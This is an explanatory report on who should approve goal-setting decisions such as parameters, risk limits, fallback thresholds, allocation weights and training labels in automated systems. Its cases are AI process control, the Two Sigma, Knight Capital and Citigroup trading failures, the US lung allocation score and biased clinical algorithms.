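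Where AI updates the control logic itself, the guidance recommends building in points where a person can intervene, which could be triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the system's state. Plants should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control if the AI's performance or safety falls too low. This fallback is especially important in fast processes. The Spanish grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, which left too little time to ask for human approval.

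But someone has to choose the fallback threshold, and the guidance doesn't say who should approve it or review later changes. Suppose an AI sets the still's temperature, which earns the plant $50 an hour more than a fixed setpoint of 110 °C. The plant goes back to 110 °C for four hours whenever two sensors disagree by more than 3 °C. Two needless fallbacks a week cost the plant $400, or nearly $21,000 a year. A manager will be tempted to raise the threshold to 6 °C, and that change deserves the same review as a change to the interlock.

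The guidance also leaves the choice of objective largely to the plant. Its worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts when a generator will fail, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The example doesn't explain who chooses between these targets when they conflict, or how. The only risk it names is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, and the target of lower maintenance costs creates an incentive to risk one. Elsewhere, the guidance tells plants to find out how often their AI raises false alarms and misses real problems, but it doesn't tell them to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

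CISA and its partners advise plants to keep updating their AI models with new data, to test the updates in simulation first, and to watch for changes that affect safety, but they don't say when an update needs the same approval as a new limit. They also expect that, as plants gain experience, software that detects anomalies will replace some fixed safety thresholds. A reviewer can ask why an interlock acts at 130 °C, but a learned boundary may have no single number to question, and it can move every time someone retrains the model. The plant would need to keep a fixed set of test cases, including some that must always shut off the steam, and run each new version through them before it takes control.

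## Model parameters, risk limits and stop decisions in trading

Trading firms also store many of their goals as numbers, and a wrong number can trigger thousands of orders before anyone notices. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades securities based on forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 it settled a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over how it had protected those models. According to the SEC's order, the firm had locked the models' code against unapproved changes but kept some of their parameters, the numbers the code reads when it runs, in a database that many employees could edit.

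The SEC found that between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller changed parameters in fourteen models that were already trading clients' money. These parameters kept the models from duplicating each other, and he often set them to zero. Some funds gained over $400 million as a result, others lost about $165 million, and the modeller's pay rose.

### How a parameter can be an objective

A firm that combines many models wants each new one to add something. If two models both notice that a share is cheap, and the firm counts both forecasts in full, it will buy twice as much on the strength of one idea. A simple way to prevent this is to subtract whatever the other models already predict:

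Forecast used = new model's forecast − k × other models' forecast

Suppose the other models expect a share to rise by 2.0% and the new one expects 2.2%. If k is 1, the firm uses only the extra 0.2%, and its combined forecast is 2.2%. If someone sets k to 0, the firm adds the whole 2.2% to the existing 2.0% and expects a rise of 4.2%, so it buys nearly twice as many shares. (The formula and figures are a simplified illustration, not Two Sigma's own.)

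The change also makes the new model look far more valuable. Its share of the forecast rises from 9% with k at 1 (0.2 points of 2.2%) to 52% with k at 0 (2.2 points of 4.2%). A firm that paid modellers by their share of the forecast would then be paying for a copy of what an existing model already supplied.

The parameter therefore passes the first of the four tests for a goal decision. Each model was supposed to find what the others had missed, but with the parameter at zero it could succeed by matching them. This change did not require editing the locked code.

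The models' total profit was a poor guide to whether anything was wrong. The gains exceeded the losses by at least $235 million, but the gains and losses went to different clients, none of whom had agreed to the larger bets.

### Why the tickets didn't help

In 2022 Two Sigma introduced tickets, written requests for parameter changes, which other staff implemented without reviewing them. An auditor who matched changes to approvals might have found a ticket for each change and passed them all.

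Two Sigma lacked an independent reviewer to read each parameter change before it took effect and assess what it would do to the model's forecasts. The reviewer would have needed to know what the parameter was for, since a request to change one number to zero looks harmless. Two Sigma could also have put the parameters under the same access controls as the code, which would have taken far less staff time than reading every change request.

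Regular tests of the live models would have been a useful backup, because they can reveal changes that nobody filed a ticket for. If a model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with the other models' when the firm approved it and 0.95 a month later, something has changed. Someone other than the modeller should choose the test data, because a modeller who wants to hide a copy can pick a period in which it looks original.

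According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), the SEC said Two Sigma took four years to deal with the weaknesses after staff raised them. The firm paid $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

### The charges against the modeller

In September 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Their announcement, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, alleges that he secretly changed models after the firm had approved them and tested them on misleading data. It also alleges that once the firm discovered the changes, he made more to hide them. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

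The SEC sued him the same day. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he presented at least fourteen models as original although his changes had made them effectively replicate other models. The agency wants him to repay his gains with interest, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and there seem to have been no public developments in either case since.

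Wu denied responsibility for the losses in a December 2023 court filing. He blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions, and wrote that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He said he was paid $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021. Prosecutors put his 2022 pay at about $23 million.

His defence is self-serving, but it is consistent with the SEC's order, which found the controls weak. If the practice really was common, a rule requiring review of every parameter change would have overwhelmed the reviewers. The firm would first have had to separate the parameters that define a model's purpose from those that researchers can safely adjust.

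Two Sigma is the trading case that most clearly supports concentrating oversight on goal decisions. Each trade presumably looked ordinary, so checking trades one by one would have revealed little. A competent review of the parameters of fourteen models could have caught the problem with a few days' work.

### Knight Capital and the missed server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after a technician missed one computer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

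The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that showed when Power Peg had filled an order, and they didn't retest the function.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused a yes-or-no setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, the setting still switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

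In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Copying approved software to eight servers is routine execution, since the answer to all four tests is no. Yet the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. If an hour of a second technician's time costs $100, the check pays for itself even if it prevents a $460 million loss only once in 4.6 million installations. A firm that moved its reviewers from routine work to studying objectives would have missed the error.

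This is a counterexample to always putting goal decisions first, but it is consistent with the ranking formula because the check was quick and the possible loss was ruinous.

Earlier decisions about goals and limits made the slip much more expensive. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they would have passed the limit in about a second. Staff watched them on a risk screen that gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them.

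A hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted ordinary business, because the account temporarily held several kinds of position. Someone would have had to decide how much interruption to accept in return for a smaller worst-case loss. Knight avoided that decision because its limit did not stop any trading.

Knight had also misread an earlier anomaly in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added a checklist item, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred. A second person reviewing the 2011 incident might have asked about the other systems nine months before the larger loss.

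Knight had a final chance to catch the problem that morning. From about 8:01, its computers sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody had the job of looking for an explanation.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

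The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the mistake through the firm's systems. The trader checked the order's size in a field that multiplied the number of units by a market price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. The trader overrode every warning that the system let traders override, then clicked OK on a final box that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.

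| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader loads the order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits block 58 orders | 291 left | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets stop 7 more | 284 left | $189 billion |
| The trading algorithm starts selling, and automatic controls suspend 242 orders | 42 left | $24.6 billion |
| The trader cancels everything after 14 minutes | Parts of 283 sold | $1.4 billion |

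Share indices in several European countries dropped for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million on the order. Its London desk had no hard limit on the total value of this kind of order, known as a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each share in a basket, which would have allowed a basket of 349 shares to reach $698 billion. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, well under the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the limit and the largest total it permits.

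The mistyped number at Citigroup was an error in routine execution, much like the missed server at Knight. No practical amount of review would have prevented all typing errors on a trading desk, but one decision about a basket limit would have made this error harmless. Citigroup's case therefore supports concentrating oversight on goal decisions more strongly than Knight's does, because the limit was the best thing for reviewers to examine.

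Citigroup added a $4 billion London limit eleven days later. This is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller mistake could get through. Warnings remain useful below the limit, but they would need a better design. The existing warning about the basket's total value did not display a figure because it depended on the missing market data. A hard limit should block the order if the system can't calculate the total.

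### Who was changing the limits

Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices swing, the desk that handled clients' electronic orders raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. The change may well have been sensible at the time, since the 5% threshold would have interrupted many sound orders, but nobody reviewed the new figure for over two years.

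The control suspended only 8 of the mistaken orders at its 15% setting. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. If approval for the 15% setting had expired every three months, it would have lapsed eight times before the accident, and someone would have had to justify keeping a pandemic setting in a calmer market.

The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. Its *Final Notice* (2024) reports that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve these changes, but the traders didn't know this and didn't get approval.

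Only 31 of the 985 changes raised the maximum. A committee reviewing every change would have had about 70 a month to examine, compared with about two if it reviewed only increases. Traders could lower a limit and later restore it to the last approved value without review, as long as anything above that value was reviewed. If restoring a limit always required new approval, traders would stop lowering it.

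Another decision accidentally removed a safeguard. In January 2021, Citigroup staff asked for certain checks in one system to be switched off because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control that caught duplicate orders. That May, the system sent more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the problem, which Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect because the disabled control raised no alarms.

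Removing a duplicate check saves time but reduces protection, so it is a trade-off. A reviewer could have approved the removal for good reasons and still missed the bug. Catching the bug required a test after the change, such as sending duplicate orders through a copy of the system to see whether it blocked them. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them.

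Citigroup's reviewers had found many of these weaknesses. Internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders in some teams overrode warnings. They also found that technology staff had still not made a limit change that a review had called for six months earlier. In March 2021 the firm gave the PRA a list of 59 improvements to its trading controls. London still had no basket limit thirteen months later, when the trader mistyped the order. A list of 59 items needs ranking by the loss each could prevent, although the vital item is easier to pick out afterwards.

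### What the rules require

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers and dealers with access to the markets. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The firm must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

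According to the SEC (2013), Knight was the first firm it penalised under this rule, and paid $12 million. A few months before the accident, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who signed a similar report noticed the error. In the annual reviews behind the certificate, Knight had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

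In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow RTS 6, a detailed standard under MiFID II, the main EU law on securities markets. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The FCA's notice summarises the main duties. A firm must test its systems before using them, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new system or substantial update. The firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and have an emergency function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also assess its own compliance every year.

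RTS 6 deals with changes more directly than the US rule does. A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading system before it is made, and larger changes need a deeper review. A firm may send an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked it and a designated person has authorised that specific trade.

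These rules would have done more to protect Knight and Citigroup than to protect Two Sigma's clients, because Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers, and the SEC's case against Two Sigma concerned its duties as an investment adviser. Even where such limits apply, they catch orders that are too large or oddly priced, so they can miss a model that copies another model but sends orders of normal size.

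The EU's review of material changes could catch somebody setting a parameter to zero, but only if the firm recognises the change as material, and a firm that thinks of parameters as data may not. The reviewer also doesn't have to be independent of the people who profit from the change. The rules require limits but largely leave firms to decide how high to set them, which is the trade-off that most needs a second opinion.

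### Stopping and restarting

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to other brokers, lists this kind of control among the case's lessons.

Without one, the technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well. Suspecting the most recent change was reasonable at first, but the technicians acted on that guess before putting the system into a safe holding state.

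Even a small chance of a serious fault can justify stopping early. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Suppose disconnecting the router for ten minutes would have cost $200,000 in lost business. Leaving a faulty router connected for that long would cost $100 million, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above 0.2%. Someone looking at billions of dollars of unexplained shares could be confident that the chance was higher than that.

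Anyone who sees the problem should therefore be able to stop trading without permission. In May 2021, the exchange noticed Citigroup's flood of duplicate orders at 14:27. The firm's technology staff sought approval from a trading desk before cancelling the parent order, and did not finish cancelling it until 14:45. At 600 a second, about 648,000 more orders went out in those 18 minutes. Seeking approval may have caused only part of the delay, but it served no useful purpose.

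Stopping also carries risks. Cancelling orders doesn't get rid of the shares a firm has already bought, and a firm that has stopped trading can't sell them or protect itself against a fall in price. Selling them quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves the firm exposed to a fall for longer. A sudden halt by a large broker also affects its customers. A separate switch for each system reduces this problem. Knight's router accounted for about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so the firm could have disconnected it and kept much of its other business running.

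Restarting needs more care, because it depends on an explanation of why the system stopped. By the figures above, whoever restarts it should be at least 99.8% sure that the fault has gone. Traders are badly placed to judge this while they are losing business every minute. RTS 6 covers one version of the problem. If an algorithm repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a staff member chosen by the firm turns it back on.

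Citigroup's arrangements in 2022 show why it matters who can release suspended orders. The team with that authority had been short of a member for a year. It was on leave on the morning of the mistake, and the clients' desk was covering for it. That desk had raised the suspension threshold to 15%, and it could also restart trading in a suspended share. As the market fell, it called other desks and checked the news to find out why, but did not connect the fall to Citigroup's own orders. Releasing the 242 suspended orders would have allowed up to $163 billion of mistaken sales to resume.

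Citigroup's internal auditors warned in 2018 that weaknesses in electronic trading could leave the bank unable to monitor properly when staff used the emergency stop and when they resumed trading. A log of each stop and restart, recording the reason and who allowed trading to resume, would fix this with little effort.

A firm can also restart a system with a low limit. If Knight had reconnected its router with an enforced limit of $5 million, a similar fault would have reached the limit in about two seconds and stopped the router again. If the router had behaved normally, the firm could have raised the limit in steps.

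The table shows one way a trading firm might divide these powers. The expiry periods are starting points, and a firm should shorten them when markets are changing quickly.

| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change a model's objective, or a parameter that affects what it aims at | A senior researcher from another team, whose pay doesn't depend on the model | Before the change, after someone outside the modeller's team repeats the approval tests |
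| Lower a risk limit, or return it to the last approved value | The head of the trading desk | Takes effect immediately and goes in the log |
| Raise a risk limit above the last approved value | A risk manager whose pay doesn't depend on the desk's profits | Before the change, expiring after 30 days |
| Send one order that a hard limit has blocked | A designated manager from outside the desk, after the risk team has checked the order | For that order only |
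| Change the rule that stops trading automatically | The head of risk, advised by traders and technology staff | Before the change, expiring after three months |
| Stop trading | Anyone in trading, technology, risk or compliance | No approval needed |
| Restart after a stop with a known cause | The risk manager on duty | After a second technician confirms the repair on every server |
| Restart after an unexplained stop | The head of risk, or a named deputy | After someone outside the shift has confirmed the cause, and with a low limit at first |

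## Targets, alert thresholds and allocation scores in clinical systems

In the United States, a computer gives each patient who could receive a donated set of lungs a score out of 100, and the organisation that recovered the lungs must offer them in order of score. The formula comes from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system under federal oversight. If a parameter in the formula is badly chosen, patients may die waiting, and that harm can't be repaid as a trading loss can.

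The network introduced this score on 9 March 2023. Its earlier system sorted patients into classes and offered lungs to one class at a time. The new score adds up points for several aims:

| Part of the score | What earns points | Maximum until May 2026 | Maximum since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Outcome | A long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
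| Blood type | Few donors with a compatible blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Few donors whose tissue the patient's antibodies would tolerate | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Few donors of a suitable size | 5 | 4.72 |
| Age | Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past donation | Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

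A committee of transplant specialists and patient representatives chose the original weights with the help of simulations. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023), a proposal written for the committee, describes some of the options. The simulations included weights of 10%, 15% and 20% for placement efficiency, and weighted urgency either the same as outcome or twice as heavily. The network adopted 10% for placement efficiency and equal weights for urgency and outcome.

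Comparing predicted results is a sensible way to choose weights, because few people can say in the abstract whether distance should count for 10% or 15%. But an inaccurate simulation can lead people to choose the wrong weights.

### The missing blood-type check

Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Patients with other blood types can accept type O lungs as well as some others. The earlier system generally offered lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor, which protected type O patients from this competition. The 2023 score dropped that rule and relied on points instead:

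Blood-type points = 5 × (100^p − 1) ÷ 99

p is the share of donors whose blood type is incompatible with the patient's. For a type O patient, p is about 0.5, which gives 0.455 points. The published weight for blood type was 5, but no patient could get as much as half a point from it.

The committee had considered giving type O patients more points. It decided not to because the simulations predicted that their transplant rate would rise under every option, so extra points seemed likely to unfairly disadvantage other patients. But the simulations had wrongly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains that the live system screened blood types correctly. The error affected only the evidence the committee used to set the points.

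In the first three months of the new score, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type increased. The share of type O lungs going to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

A reviewer could have caught the problem by asking how many points a type O patient would receive, or by counting the incompatible transplants in the simulation, which should have been close to zero. The committee caught it fairly quickly because its monitoring plan included transplants by blood type. The committee received the three-month report in July 2023, and analysts found the fault while trying to explain why the results differed from the prediction.

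The correction took effect on 27 September 2023, after the score had been in use for 202 days. It gave type O patients the full 5 points, 11 times as many as before. The weight for blood type stayed at 5, so someone who compared only the weights would have seen no change.

### What the correction achieved

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about 2,800 adults waiting in the 201 days before the correction with a similar number in the 201 days after it. They adjusted for urgency, height, transplant hospital and other differences. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (plausible range 13% to 47%), from 40% to 52% of the pre-correction rate for type A patients.

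The correction redistributed the same supply of lungs among patients. Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the corrected points had applied from the start, about 58 more type O patients would have had transplants by late September. About five fewer type O patients would have died or become too ill for surgery, but about five more patients with type A or B blood would have done so, leaving the total at about 105. The case for the correction therefore rests on fairness between patients, and a committee that looked only at total deaths would have had no reason to make it.

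The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could have affected the result. For example, hospitals began recovering more lungs from type O donors in February 2024. But the result was much the same when the researchers used only the first four months of each period.

The correction also narrowed the gap between tall and short patients, although the points for height stayed the same. Before the correction, a patient 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of a patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one part of a combined score changes how much every other part matters, sometimes unexpectedly.

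Lungs also travelled farther. The median distance was 193 nautical miles before the 2023 score, 379 in the last three months before the correction and 417 in the three months after it. (A nautical mile is about 1.85 km.)

### The 2025 emergency change

The organisations that recover organs sometimes skip down the ranked list to a hospital that will take the organ quickly, which the network calls allocation out of sequence. In 2024 this happened with about 15% of lungs.

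In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that the practice had grown since the 2023 score began. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes what followed. The expert committee had been planning further help for type O patients, but the network's Board told it to simplify the system first, since a fairer ranking won't help anyone if the people placing organs don't follow it. On 20 November 2025 the Board used its emergency powers to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, and the network cut every other weight in proportion. The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

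The new policy also turned distance into points with one new formula instead of the previous two. The table applies the published formulas to patients at three distances from the donor. The middle column shows what would have happened if only the weight had changed.

| Distance from the donor | Points under the old formulas | Old formulas with a 15% weight | Points under the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
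| 50 nautical miles | 9.83 | 14.75 | 14.70 |
| 400 nautical miles | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |
| Points lost between 50 and 1,000 | 2.65 | 3.98 | 10.95 |

A patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 2.7 points less than one 50 miles away, and now scores about 11 points less. The larger weight accounts for only 1.3 points of this 8.3-point increase in the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from distances between 400 and 1,000 miles, where each additional 100 miles now lowers the score by 1.5 points instead of 0.2. In late 2023, about half of the transplanted lungs travelled more than 400 miles.

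It is easier to judge these points after converting them into something that matters to patients, in the same way as the weights in the syrup plant's score. The formula for urgency is:

Urgency points = maximum × (25^(1 − d ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24

Here, d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and in distance from the donor. One is 50 miles away and expects to survive the whole year, and the other is 1,000 miles away. Under the old score, the more distant patient ranked higher if they could expect to live less than about 221 days. The new score lowers that threshold to about 82 days.

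The change also reversed some of the protection for type O patients. For a type O donor's lungs, a type O patient 1,000 miles away used to rank 2 points above an otherwise identical type A patient 50 miles away, but now ranks 6.5 points below. The published weight for blood type fell only from 5 to 4.72.

The Board's resolution, reproduced in OPTN's (2025) meeting summary, specifies the 15% weight but doesn't mention the new distance formula. The Board members heard about the formula because the committee's chair had just presented it as part of the option. But someone who read only the resolution would expect a patient 1,000 miles away to lose about 4 points instead of 11.

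### The arguments for and against

The expert committee had met three days before the Board's vote. According to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025), all 12 members who voted wanted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring it. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change. Nine chose the version the Board later adopted, and three abstained. Patient groups are right that the experts unanimously opposed the change, but the Board did pick the version the experts considered least bad.

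The simulations predicted that this version would cut the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduce the number of transplant hospitals among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Shorter patients and children might receive slightly fewer transplants.

Going from 16 hospitals to 14 may not make much difference. One member explained that the first hospitals to receive an offer have an hour to reply, and each patient on the list then adds 30 minutes. Working through 20 patients can take 11 hours however close together their hospitals are. Members also asked how often the cause was a hospital turning down lungs at the last moment, which a new distance formula wouldn't prevent.

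HRSA's representative replied that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation the most, and had held up better in the West. This regional pattern is better evidence than a national trend, although regions differ in other ways. The representative added that the network now faced legal liability and that growing legal costs were diverting money from patients.

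The strongest reason to wait was that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was already falling. The Board's summary reports that it was approaching its level from before the 2023 score, without any change to the formula. Some Board members doubted this would last, because people may have been following the rules only while under scrutiny. They also wanted to resume work on similar scores for other organs.

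HRSA's representative expected useful data within about two months, and another attendee said that the network could withdraw the policy if it harmed a group of patients. But two months is too short to detect most changes in deaths. In the study by Lyden and colleagues, about 29 adults every two months died or became too ill while waiting. Chance alone could easily move that number between 18 and 40, so a 20% increase, or six more patients, would not be detectable. An analyst from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which studies the system's data, gave the committee a similar warning and added that patients may also reach surgery in worse condition, which a count of deaths doesn't measure.

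### How well the emergency route worked

The emergency route was meant to save time by letting the Board change the score before consulting the public, but the change took 168 days to come into force. The 2023 correction took 34 days from the start of its two-week public comment period. The network could have consulted patients in the ordinary way between November and May without delaying the change.

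However, the emergency change lapses after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it, and the network had to ask for public comments within the first six. If the Board does nothing, the old score should return on 7 May 2027. To keep the change, the Board has to vote for it again, with evidence that it didn't have the first time.

The network's plan for gathering this evidence is also sensible. It treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period of "increased AOOS awareness" (AOOS stands for allocation out of sequence). Comparing the new score with that period rather than 2024 should avoid crediting it with an improvement that began earlier. The plan tracks results by blood type, height and age, among other things.

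The public comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July 2026 (OPTN, 2026). *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026) summarises the case made by patient groups, who object that the Board skipped prior consultation, overrode the experts and put hard-to-match patients at greater risk. Seventeen patient organisations backed the campaign. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, argued that the Board had shown neither that the problem justified a major change nor that this change would solve it.

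The association of organisations that recover organs, in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, asked the network to send the policy back for full modelling, although its members might have been expected to welcome shorter journeys. The association supported the aim of following the ranking, but said that late refusals were an important cause of departures from it and that skipping the list sometimes prevents an organ from being wasted.

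Outsiders had little data. HRSA was still developing public figures on out-of-sequence allocation by organ when a Board member asked for them in June, according to OPTN (2026). A website fault had also been hiding new comments for about two weeks.

The Board doesn't appear to have decided yet whether to keep the change, so the new lung score remains in force. The agenda for the Board's August meeting had no vote on the score (OPTN, 2026), and the recent announcements that OPTN listed in late November didn't include a decision either.

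### Predicting cost instead of illness

The lung score's aims are at least explicit. In other clinical systems, the training label sets the aim, and a convenient label can be a poor substitute for what the hospital wants. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019).

One study examined software that US hospitals and insurers used to find patients with complex health needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The software predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration, and those in the top 45% went to their doctor for further assessment.

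The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients, so they could compare how ill patients with the same score were. Among patients at the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software didn't use race as an input, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software correctly predicted these lower costs, and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

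An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The reviewer had to compare the scores with how sick patients were, which was what the hospital cared about. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had equal chances of qualifying, the share of Black patients in the top group would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

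They also trained new models on the same data to see how much the label mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of label was a single decision, probably made by a few people, and changing it nearly doubled Black patients' share of the group.

Illness isn't a perfect label either. A count of conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure, and it includes only diagnosed conditions, so patients with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. A programme meant to save money might also have a reason to consider cost, in which case the hospital should decide openly how much cost counts.

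The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to the maker's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, asking it either to show that the software didn't discriminate or to stop using it.

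In 2024 the federal government adopted a rule against discrimination by tools that support patient care decisions. Hospitals and insurers that take federal money must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search for tools that use race as an input wouldn't have found this one, although the rule's general ban on discrimination is broader.

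### Default thresholds and local ones

When a hospital buys alert software, the threshold is often already set. The supplier chose it using its own test patients, who may be quite unlike the hospital's.

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. At the default threshold, it catches 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy patients. The supplier tested it on 1,000 X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung, so it raised 450 correct alerts and 50 false ones. At the hospital, only 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition. The software catches 18 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so about five out of six alerts are wrong, even though the software is as accurate as it was in the supplier's test.

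The hospital could raise the threshold until the software clears 97% of healthy patients but catches only 80% of cases. It would then catch 16 cases and raise about 29 false alarms. That is 69 fewer false alarms and two more missed cases, or about 34 false alarms avoided for each additional missed case. An emergency department where a doctor looks at every X-ray within minutes might accept that trade, but a clinic where unflagged X-rays wait until the next day probably shouldn't.

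Choosing a local threshold takes more data than a hospital might expect. If a hospital tests the software on 1,000 of its past X-rays and the software catches 18 of the 20 cases among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. That range is too wide to distinguish a threshold that catches 90% of cases from one that catches 80%. With 200 known cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points, but the hospital would need to search its archive for them. A small hospital may do better to keep the default threshold and count the alerts and missed cases for a few months.

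Accepting a default without checking it locally can lead to missed cases and false alerts. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals were using. They used data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and a threshold within the supplier's recommended range. The software raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was correct, but it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

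A different threshold couldn't have fixed this, because the software was not very good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but raised even more false alarms. Before looking for the best threshold, a hospital should check whether any threshold gives an acceptable result.

### Which changes the FDA reviews

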